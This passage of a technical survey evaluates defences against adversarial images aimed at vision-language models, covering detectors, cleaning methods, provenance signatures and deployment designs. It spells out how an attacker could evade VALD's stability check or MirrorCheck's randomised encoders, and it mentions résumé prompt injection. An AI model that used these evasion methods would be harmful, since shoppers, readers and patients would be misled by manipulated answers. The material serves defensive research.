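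The new classifier receives an altered image $\hat{x}$ that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. If the original system accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier uses its label. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds because $x$ itself is within range and the system accepts it. The image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from $x$, and every accepted image within that distance has the correct label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

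This classifier is impossible to run in practice because it has too many images to search. At a distance of 4/255, each colour value can take up to nine values, so a 224-by-224 image has up to $9^{150{,}528}$ versions. The result still helps judge whether a claim about a detector is plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data seems to limit the robustness of classifiers more than computing power does. A claim about a detector should therefore be as surprising as the matching claim about a classifier.

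In his invented example, which uses the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known result for such a classifier without extra data was about 79%. He applied the same check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

The theorem covers fixed labels, so it applies directly to a VLM question with one right answer, such as which medicine a box contains. It could also extend to open-ended answers, because the proof needs only a fixed test of which outputs are acceptable for the clean image $x$. For slant, that test could be whether the rate of positive answers stays within five percentage points of the clean image's rate. The same steps would then turn a detector that reliably catches slant at 8/255 into a very slow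 system that keeps the rate within that margin at 4/255. This extension is an inference from the proof, not part of Tramèr's paper.

The check is harder to apply to free text because there are fewer results to compare a claim with. Image classification research has years of results on how well resistant classifiers perform, but VLM research has few such figures and no agreed test of acceptable tone. The theorem also concerns the worst perturbation that exists, which a real attacker might not find. It does not show that any particular detector fails, or that detectors are useless against attackers who don't know about them.

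Conversely, a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$, so progress on resistant encoders would also be progress on detection. Tramèr considered adversarial training the only defence without a proof behind it that had held up over time. Its measured results are often modest, as with the encoders described earlier, but they usually come from attacks on the whole defence.

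### JPEG compression and a moving patch

Zhang and colleagues then tested the same three cleaning methods against a version of their slant attack that uses a visible patch instead of a faint perturbation. They used the moving-patch technique of Bailey and colleagues, which varies the patch's position during the search. The table gives the share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4, which was 18% for clean images.

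| Cleaning method | Faint perturbation | Moving patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| JPEG compression | 23% | 52% |
| Gaussian noise | 66% | 55% |
| DiffPure | 23% | 25% |

JPEG compression removed most of the slant caused by the faint perturbation but little of the slant caused by the patch. One likely reason is that a patch can use large, coarse changes, which compression preserves. The negative-sentiment attack gave a similar result, with 26% of answers negative after JPEG compression, compared with 16% for clean images.

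DiffPure held up much better, at 25% positive and 18% negative. This result does not show that DiffPure resists an attacker who knows about it, because the moving-patch technique does not by itself include DiffPure in the search. A full attack would have to compute gradients through many denoising steps and average over the random noise. That takes a lot of compute, and a researcher who simplifies the calculation could easily end up with a search that stops making progress.

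The patch is also easy to see and may cover part of what the user is asking about. Zhang and colleagues call both their defences and their adaptive attacks preliminary, and leave open whether an attacker could get past the cleaning with a faint perturbation. Against JPEG, an attacker could start with the gradient workaround described above.

### Cropping, and the rest of VALD

M-Attack, one of the three attacks used to test VALD, crops the image repeatedly while it searches for a perturbation. Cropping is also one of VALD's edits, so the test shows how an edit performs against an attack that already allows for it, even though M-Attack was not designed to defeat VALD. Kadvil and colleagues tested each edit alone, using the same caption score as before. Cropping recovered none of the lost score on the attacked images. LLaVA scored 0.360 without a defence and 0.359 with cropping alone.

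The edits that M-Attack does not use worked well. Hiding pixels raised the score to 0.687, JPEG compression to 0.701 and blurring to 0.707. VALD's mixture of all four edits reached 0.673, lower than any of those three, probably because some of its copies were useless crops. Kadvil and colleagues accept the lower score because a defender does not know which edit an attacker has prepared for. That is sensible when the attacker has prepared for only one, but an attacker who has read the paper can include all four in the search and average over them, much as M-Attack does with crops.

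Kadvil and colleagues report no attack optimised against VALD's full pipeline. They write that VALD can handle even attacks optimised for the target model, and two of their attacks did use the model's image encoder, but such attacks aren't optimised to get past the defence as well.

An attacker who knows how VALD works would probably start with its stability check. VALD skips its later stages if an image's embedding stays stable under the ten edits, so an attacker who passes this check doesn't have to fool the language model that merges the captions. The attacker could try to pass it by adding a term to the search that keeps the edited copies' embeddings close to the altered image's. Computing that term requires only the image encoder, which is public for many open models. It is unknown how often this would succeed. Moving the embedding to the wrong place and keeping it there under cropping,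 blurring and compression is harder than just moving it.

### MirrorCheck's random components

Fares and colleagues tested MirrorCheck, which compares an image with one generated from its caption, against an attacker who knows the defence. The version designed for such attackers picks the image generator and the encoders at random for each image, and adds a little random noise to the encoders' weights. The researchers argue that this makes attacks computationally intractable, because the attacker must predict which components the defender will use.

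MirrorCheck picks five encoders out of ten and one generator out of four, which gives about 1,000 combinations, but an attacker does not have to predict the choice. MirrorCheck averages the similarity over the encoders it picks, and the expected value of that average is the average over all ten, so an attacker can target all ten at once. The adaptive attack in the MirrorCheck paper does this. It also averages over the noise and uses a small trained network to pass gradients around the written caption, which would otherwise block them. In these respects the test follows good practice.

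In the main test, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy approached 95% with three encoders at the two lower noise levels, and exceeded 98% with seven or more at every noise level. Accuracy was still among the highest when the defender used all ten encoders in the pool and so chose none at random. More noise did not help much, since the highest noise level gave only 71% with a single encoder. The benefit seems to come from requiring one perturbation to fool many different encoders at once.

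The test used only ten pairs of source image and target. Even if the detector had caught all ten attacked images, the true share of such images that evade it could be as high as 26%. The search also ran for only 100 steps, compared with 2,000 for the slant attacks, and the gradients were only as accurate as the small network's imitation of the real path from image to caption. Either limitation could have weakened the attack.

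A second adaptive attack had a different objective and gave much lower figures. In this attack, the attacker knew either all the encoders in use or all but one.

| Encoders in use | Knows all | Knows all, weights noisy | Knows all but one | Knows all but one, weights noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 65% | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| 4 | 65% | 75% | 65% | 80% |
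| 5 | 75% | 85% | 75% | 90% |

When the attacker knew every encoder, accuracy was between 50% and 85%. Fares and colleagues describe this as still high, which is generous, because guessing would score 50% if half of the images were clean, as in the main experiments. Keeping one encoder secret helped a lot when the defence used only that encoder, and little or not at all when it used three or more. A perturbation that fools several encoders may well fool another.

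The two tests used different attacker objectives and required the attack to work on different numbers of encoders, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Tramèr's check gives a reason to be cautious about the higher figures. If the 98% figure meant robust detection at 8/255, it would imply that a slow captioning system could work almost as well at 4/255 as on clean images. AdPO, one of the better trained encoders described earlier, lost more than half of its caption score at 4/255.

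### Attackers can try again

A defender may find a 95% detection rate reassuring, but the attacker needs only one image that works. If a defence stops each attempt with probability $q$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ gets through is

$$1-q^n$$

With $q=0.95$, the attacker succeeds with probability 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. Raising $q$ to 0.99 increases the number of attempts needed for those probabilities to only about 69 and 230. The original slant attack took between one and three and a half hours per image on one or two graphics processors, so 45 attempts would take between two days and a week. A search that includes the defence would take longer.

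Because attackers can run such trials in private, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues treat their own success rates as lower bounds. The attacker doesn't need to see the detector's score, because a biased answer shows that the detector let the image through.

Attempts may not be independent, however. Suppose the attack gets through half the time on one picture in ten, and never on the rest. The average is still 5%, but 45 attempts on a single picture now have only about a 10% chance of producing a success. An attacker who can use any landmark photo can try a different picture each time, which brings the chance back to 90%. An attacker who needs to alter one particular competitor's product photo will probably fail. Reporting only the average success rate hides this difference.

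Randomness in a defence helps the defender because an image that passes the attacker's private test once by luck may then fail for most users. Without randomness, an image that passes the test will pass for every user of the same system. The attacker can respond by testing each candidate many times and keeping the one that passes most often, but this takes more queries.

### What the extra constraints cost the attacker

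A defence can be worth having even if some attacker can beat it, because each extra condition an image must satisfy limits the attacker's options. An image that satisfies all of them may be harder to make, less effective or easier to see.

The evidence partly supports this reply. Fares and colleagues measured how closely the model's captions matched the attacker's target caption. The average similarity was 0.73 for ordinary attack images and between 0.60 and 0.67 for adaptive ones. Evading the detector evidently made the attack less accurate, though a caption can miss the target and still mislead a user. The moving patch had to be visible to survive JPEG compression.

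The response-profile detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far also weakened against an adaptive attacker but did not fail completely. Its AUROC was 77% to 86%, which under the normal-curve assumption used earlier corresponds to catching roughly 27% to 45% of altered images at a 5% false-positive rate.

An attacker can recover some of the lost effect by using a larger perturbation. Under M-Attack, LLaVA with VALD scored 0.702 at 8/255, 0.673 at 16/255 and 0.623 at 24/255. The last score is still well above the undefended model's 0.429 at 8/255, but it is below the 0.648 that the older SmoothVLM scored at 24/255. M-Attack was also not designed with VALD in mind, so an attacker who targets VALD could need a smaller perturbation to achieve the same effect.

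Fares and colleagues argue that the attacker faces conflicting requirements, because a malicious caption has to differ greatly from the picture but must match it to pass the detector. But the conflict disappears if the perturbation also fools the encoders used for the check, and it hardly arises for slanted captions, which can still match the picture.

The argument that an attack takes too much computing also depends on how many people one image reaches. A week of computing, which is a lot for misleading one person, is very little when thousands of shoppers will ask about the picture.

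### Reading a robustness claim

Someone judging a published defence can ask the following questions.

- **When did the attack images come into being?** Images from an existing collection, or from an attack published before the defence, test only attackers who don't know about it.
- **Which parts of the defence did the search include?** Look for the cleaning step, the detector's score and any vote. For a system with stages, check whether an image that passes the first stage skips the others.
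- **How did the researchers handle randomness and missing gradients?** They should state how many random draws they averaged at each step, and what they used in place of steps such as JPEG rounding or written captions.
- **Does the attack get stronger as the budget grows?** With no limit, an attacker could replace the picture entirely, so an attack that aims at a false answer should then nearly always succeed. If success levels off well below that, suspect the search.
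- **What counts as a success?** The useful figure is the share of images that draw the biased answer and also evade the detector, with the threshold fixed in advance at a stated false-positive rate.
- **How many images and attempts were there?** Ten detections out of ten leave room for a 26% failure rate. Results for each picture after many attempts are more informative than an average after one.
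- **Which kind of answer did the attacker want?** A strong result on false descriptions says little about slant.
- **What would the claim imply at half the budget?** If a detector's results imply a resistant model far better than any that exists, a weak attack is the likelier explanation.

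## Combining the checks in a deployed system

No check described so far reliably catches both slanted and false answers, so a working defence has to combine several. How to combine them depends largely on how rare attacks are.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images, and attackers have altered 100 of them. Its detector catches 99% of altered images and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones, which is about what Kadvil and colleagues measured for VALD on LLaVA. The detector flags 99 of the altered images, along with

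$$0.04\times 999{,}900\approx 40{,}000$$

clean ones. Only about one flagged image in 400 is an attack.

A service that refused every flagged image would reject about 40,000 ordinary pictures to stop 99 attacks. Attackers could also exploit the refusals. A seller who could get a competitor's photo flagged would remove that product from every comparison. Having staff review the flagged images instead would take about 670 hours at one minute per image, and many perturbations are too faint for them to see.

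A second detector could narrow down the flagged images. For an image that both detectors flag to be more likely altered than clean, the second must be about 400 times as likely to flag an altered image as a clean one. Flagging 90% of the altered images and 0.2% of the clean ones would be enough, leaving 89 attacks and 80 false alarms. The two detectors would also have to make their mistakes on different images. If both flag the same clean images, such as grainy night photographs, the second removes few of the first one's errors.

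When a check flags an image, the best response is to switch to a more careful way of answering. VALD does this by merging the captions of several edited copies of the image. A false alarm then uses extra computing time, but the user still gets an answer.

### What the careful route costs

Kadvil and colleagues timed VALD with LLaVA on one graphics processor. A caption took 1.8 seconds without a defence and 1.9 seconds when the image passed the early check. That check is cheap because the encoder processes all the edited copies in one batch. An image that went through every stage took 22.9 seconds, of which captioning took 18. If a share $f$ of the images goes through every stage, the average time in seconds is

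$$1.9(1-f)+22.9f=1.9+21f$$

With $f$ at 5%, VALD takes just under 3 seconds per image on average. SmoothVLM, which captions copies of every image, took 52.7 seconds. On one processor, a million images would take about 34 days with VALD, 21 days without a defence and 610 days with SmoothVLM.

The average time stays low only if attacks are rare and the threshold suits the service's images. When attackers had altered 5% of the images in the team's own test, the average was 3.8 seconds, because the system had to process false alarms as well as attacks. A badly set threshold that sent 20% of images through every stage would raise the average to 6.1 seconds. Someone could also deliberately slow the service down by uploading suspicious-looking images, since each one takes almost 13 times as much computing as captioning an image without the defense. Limiting uploads per account would help against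 this.

Although the average wait is 3 seconds, some users wait 23 seconds. The captions don't depend on each other, so a service with spare processors could produce them in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. These timings are for one short description by a small model, so a service that writes long answers would have to measure its own.

Some requests, such as questions about medicines, should take the careful route even if the early check doesn't flag the image, because a wrong answer is dangerous. But always running VALD would not solve the problem of slant, which may remain after captions are merged.

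### Asking the model what it sees

A model that perceives the wrong object will often name it if the answer is long enough. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues perturbed a photo of worn-out, unbranded shoes towards a picture of Nike Air Jordans and asked Grok which of two pairs to buy. Grok recommended the worn pair over a new one and mentioned its Air Jordan styling. Anyone who compared that answer with the photo could spot the mistake. Requiring a one-sentence answer can remove this clue, as with the Tylenol box described earlier.

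Before answering the user, the service can ask the model in a separate request what the object is, which brand it belongs to and what words are visible, then show the reply next to the final answer. This request doesn't depend on the user's wording, so an instruction such as "Answer in one sentence" shortens only the final answer. That matters most on a platform like X, where the attacker may have written the user's question.

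Software can do some of the comparing. If the model identifies a supplement but reads the name of an acne drug on the box, the service can detect the contradiction and ask the user to type in the name before giving any advice. There is some reason to expect such contradictions, because Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues found that models often included the original lettering in their answers, even at the large perturbation budget that medicine boxes required.

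Asking about the text can also lead the model to better sources. In the test with a perturbed news article, the question "what does this article say about the person?" led the model to read the headline, find the full article on the web and name the right person. A separate text-recognition program would read the text independently of the VLM. Attackers could try to fool that program too, but then one perturbation would have to fool both the program and the VLM.

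Having the model state what it sees helps less when the user can't judge whether it is right, as with the mushrooms described earlier. In another test, the researchers perturbed a picture of a pufferfish, which can be deadly to eat, towards a picture of an edible rockfish. Grok recommended cooking the fish at home and supplied a recipe. A service is safer if it refuses to declare any wild food edible from a photograph. The check also does nothing against slant, because a model can correctly identify a stock chart and still give a biased opinion of it.

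### Signed records of an image's origin

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching signed records to media files. A camera or editing program records where the file came from and how it has changed, and signs the record in a way that ties it to the file's contents. If someone later changes the pixels without recording the change, the signature should no longer match, so the check works without assumptions about what a perturbation looks like.

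However, an attacker can remove the record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that these credentials are optional and that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a picture strip them out. The perturbation can still work after a screenshot has removed the record. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues report that a screenshot of any altered image in their paper is enough to mislead a reverse image search. Since most legitimate pictures also lack a record, the service can infer almost nothing from its absence.

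A valid record does not prove that the content is true, and how much to trust the record depends on who signed it (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026, *Media Integrity and Authentication*). Attackers may also get a trusted device to sign for them. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but an Adobe checking tool still accepted the signature. A second tool rejected it, and neither tool reported the revocation. The same method would presumably work for a perturbed photograph.

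Golaszewski and colleagues found other faults in the C2PA standard. Attackers can replace the signing date without detection, and can change data that the signature doesn't cover, such as the location on a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. Some legitimate records also stop validating. One image from an Arizona government pilot passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The team advises against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence for now.

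Young and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, are more hopeful. They recommend adding an invisible watermark that leads back to the signed record if an upload strips the record from the image. But a watermark built to survive changes to the picture may also survive a perturbation, and would then link the altered image to the original's genuine record. The service would have to check the pixels against the record, or fetch the original and answer about that. The Microsoft team also accepts that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence records without secure hardware inside it.

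Legitimate edits, such as cropping, break the camera's signature just as a perturbation does. Under C2PA the editing program signs the new version, so the service has to trust that program as well. VerITAS, a system by Datta, Chen and Boneh, removes the need to trust the program. The editor attaches a mathematical proof that the published picture is the result of applying a stated edit, such as a crop, to a photo that a trusted camera signed. The proof does not reveal the original photo. An attacker who perturbs the picture can't prove that it is only a crop of the signed photo.

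Producing these proofs takes a lot of memory. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026) report in *HyperVerITAS* that the original system needed 75 to 120 gigabytes for a 30-megapixel image and failed above 4 megapixels on a laptop with 36 gigabytes. Their version proved a crop of a 33-megapixel image on that laptop in 6.6 minutes, using 27 gigabytes. A news agency could accept that for its important pictures. However, the prototype covers only cropping and conversion to grey, and websites routinely compress images as well.

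For now, signed records are most useful for choosing between copies of a picture. If a service can find a copy with a valid signature from a publisher it knows, it should use that copy to answer.

### Old images in long conversations

A Visual Memory Injection image can leave answers unaffected until the user raises a particular topic, so a long run of normal answers does not show that the image is clean. Schlarmann and Hein found that if a planted recommendation leaked into unrelated answers at all, it did so early in the conversation. If it doesn't leak in the first few exchanges, it probably won't appear until the user raises the topic.

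The simplest remedy is to remove the picture once the conversation has moved on, keep a short factual description of it, and restore the picture if the user refers to it again. After removing it, the service must reprocess the remaining text from scratch, because the model stores intermediate results for each word it reads, and the results for every word after the picture reflect the picture. If the earlier answers did not mention the planted product, the remaining text should carry little of the attack. This is an inference from how the attack works, not a measured result.

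To detect attacks as well as avoid them, a service can answer each advice question twice, once with the image in context and once without it. Checking an image before the user asks anything requires guessing the attacker's topic, but here the user's question supplies it. If, for example, only the answer generated with the image recommends GameStop shares, the service should send the other answer and keep the image for inspection.

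The service still has to supply the image for questions about it. If a user returns to a stock chart after ten exchanges, any perturbation in the chart comes back with it, so the service should run its image checks again. If the operator has updated the detector since the upload, it might catch something the old version missed.

### Watching a source over time

A single slanted answer is weak evidence, but a service can pool many answers about images from the same seller, website or account. Suppose an assistant recommends a seller's products in 20% of comparisons, and in 35% after the seller replaces the photos but leaves prices and descriptions alone. With the error limits used earlier (5% false alarms and 90% detection), the service needs about 150 answers from before the change and 150 from after it to detect the increase.

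With 10,000 sellers, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 500 are wrongly flagged. Cutting the rate to one in 10,000 reduces that to about one, but raises the number of answers needed for each period to roughly 440. A popular seller's whole product range may attract that many questions, but a single photo rarely will.

This proposal is based on arithmetic, and it has clear weaknesses. An attacker can spread altered images over many accounts, or alter the photos from the first day so that there are no earlier, unaltered ones to compare against. Honest sellers can also produce the same jump by hiring a better photographer. When a seller is flagged, the system should therefore run the comparison between original and cleaned images, which cancels most of what a good photograph adds.

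### Limiting how far a verdict spreads

Attackers can test images in private and publish only the ones that work, so some will get through the checks. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues suggest that platforms limit the reach of VLM answers, label them as possibly manipulated, and build ways to spread retractions when an answer turns out to be false. To retract answers, a platform needs records of which ones came from the same image, including resized copies, and who saw them.

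A limit on reach buys time for somebody to notice the error. Suppose one viewer in 1,000 recognises a false verdict and reports it. After 3,000 views, the chance that at least one person has done so is

$$1-0.999^{3000}\approx 95\%$$

A platform could therefore stop promoting a verdict at 3,000 views until it has checked for reports. The reporting rate of one in 1,000 is invented. The real rate may well be higher for a forged claim about the moon landing, but it could be close to zero for a poisonous mushroom, and then the limit only caps the number of people misled.

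Someone also has to read the reports. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues sent their findings to xAI, which runs Grok, through its public security channel in February 2026 and had received no reply by the time they published.

### A fact-checking bot

The bot answers in public when someone asks whether a picture is real. The attacker controls the picture and often the question, and needs only one convincing verdict to screenshot and share. The likely attack is false perception, as with the "fake news" photographs described earlier. This attack works on commercial models, so buying access to a better-known model doesn't prevent it.

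The most useful change is to check the event separately from the picture. If a post is captioned "Apollo 11, 1969", a text-only model can check the caption without seeing the image. The bot can then reply that the landing happened, but that it can't tell from the picture alone whether this copy is unaltered. That answer is less satisfying than "real" or "fake", but a perturbation can't change the part about the landing. For screenshots of articles, the bot should read the headline and search for it. It should also ask the vision model its own questions about what the image shows, and identify people from text rather than from their faces.

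A delay of 23 seconds is tolerable in a public thread, so every image can go through the full set of consistency checks. The bot should not treat agreement among the answers as proof that they are correct, because they can all share the same mistake. A person should review any verdict that contradicts well-documented history before the platform shows it widely.

The checks can still fail on breaking news, because a new photograph may have no caption the bot can trust, no article to find and no signed record. The bot should decline to give a verdict on such pictures, though it will lose some users to a rival that gives one. Operators can look for two signs of failure: conflicting verdicts on near-identical copies of a picture, and a cluster of accounts asking the same narrowly worded question about one picture.

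### A shopping assistant

Sellers supply the images and have a direct financial motive to manipulate them. They may perturb a photo of their own product so that the model takes it for a luxury brand, or a photo of a competitor's product so that the model takes it for a toy. If the shop runs an open model, or a private version of one, sellers may also perturb images to insert praise or a promotion into the model's answers.

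A shop's catalogue lists each product's brand, model and price, which makes it a better source than the photo for identifying the product. The assistant should therefore take the product's identity from the catalogue and use the photo only for details such as colour and shape. Software can also prompt the VLM to name the product in each photo, then compare the answer with the listing. If the VLM's answer is a Rolex and the listing describes a $50 watch from another brand, the photo needs a closer look, whatever the cause of the mismatch.

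The shop can also run the checks once, when the seller uploads the photo, and reuse the result for every customer, which makes slow checks practical. In the earlier calculation, detecting slant by comparing an original with a cleaned copy took about 85 answers for each version. At 1.8 seconds an answer, that is about five minutes per photo, or three and a half days on one processor for the 1,000 products that customers ask about most. The shop must check again when a seller replaces a photo or when it changes the model.

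When a product has an official manufacturer's photo, the shop can also compare the seller's photo with it. If a plain pixel comparison finds the two nearly identical but the VLM describes a different product in the seller's photo, somebody has probably altered that photo, and the shop can use the official one instead. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they showed Claude Opus 4.6 a portrait next to its perturbed copy, and the model described two people of different genders. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake.

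An assistant built into a web browser has none of these advantages, because other people control the pages it reads. It can still give more weight to a listing's text than to its photo, although a dishonest seller also writes the text.

Judgements of style are the main remaining risk. A remark such as "The left one looks more premium" doesn't name a product or contradict the catalogue. The shop could keep such remarks out of recommendations, although some customers want them. It should also watch for a sudden rise in how often a product is recommended after its photo changes. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues expect commercial attackers to choose images that would pass as routine submissions in a later audit, so the shop should keep each file exactly as the seller uploaded it.

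### A document summariser

Suppose a company uses a VLM to summarise scanned reports, résumés and screenshots of articles. The person who supplies the document often wants a favourable summary, so slant is the more likely attack, particularly if the company runs an open model. False perception is also possible. Most models misidentified the subject of an altered *New York Times* article as Elon Musk, when the article reported the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki. A summary with the same mistake would report that Musk had died.

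Most of a document is text, so the strongest measure is to keep the page image away from the model that writes the summary. A text-recognition program extracts the words, and a language model summarises them. The perturbation can then act only by making the program misread letters, which gives an attacker much less control than setting the tone of a whole answer. Photographs and charts go separately to a VLM, which answers narrow questions, such as what a chart's first and last values are. The summarising model receives the answers as text.

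Cleaning the page image or switching to a FARE encoder is a poor substitute, because both make text harder for the model to read.

A résumé can contain written instructions to praise the applicant, perhaps in letters too pale for a manager to notice, and text extraction will pass them on with everything else. This is ordinary prompt injection, and the company needs a separate defence against it. Extraction also loses layout, so a table may come out with its columns mixed up. When the extracted text is too garbled to use, the system should ask for the original file instead of showing the page to the VLM. Otherwise, an attacker can get an image to the VLM by sending pages that extract badly.

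Charts remain exposed because a model can misread a value as easily as it can misjudge a trend. For important decisions, the company should ask for the underlying numbers. Praise or criticism that the extracted text doesn't support is the sign that the checks have failed. Staff can look for it by comparing a random sample of summaries with their source documents. The sample should include summaries that nobody has complained about, because a manager who reads a favorable summary of a weak applicant has no reason to complain.
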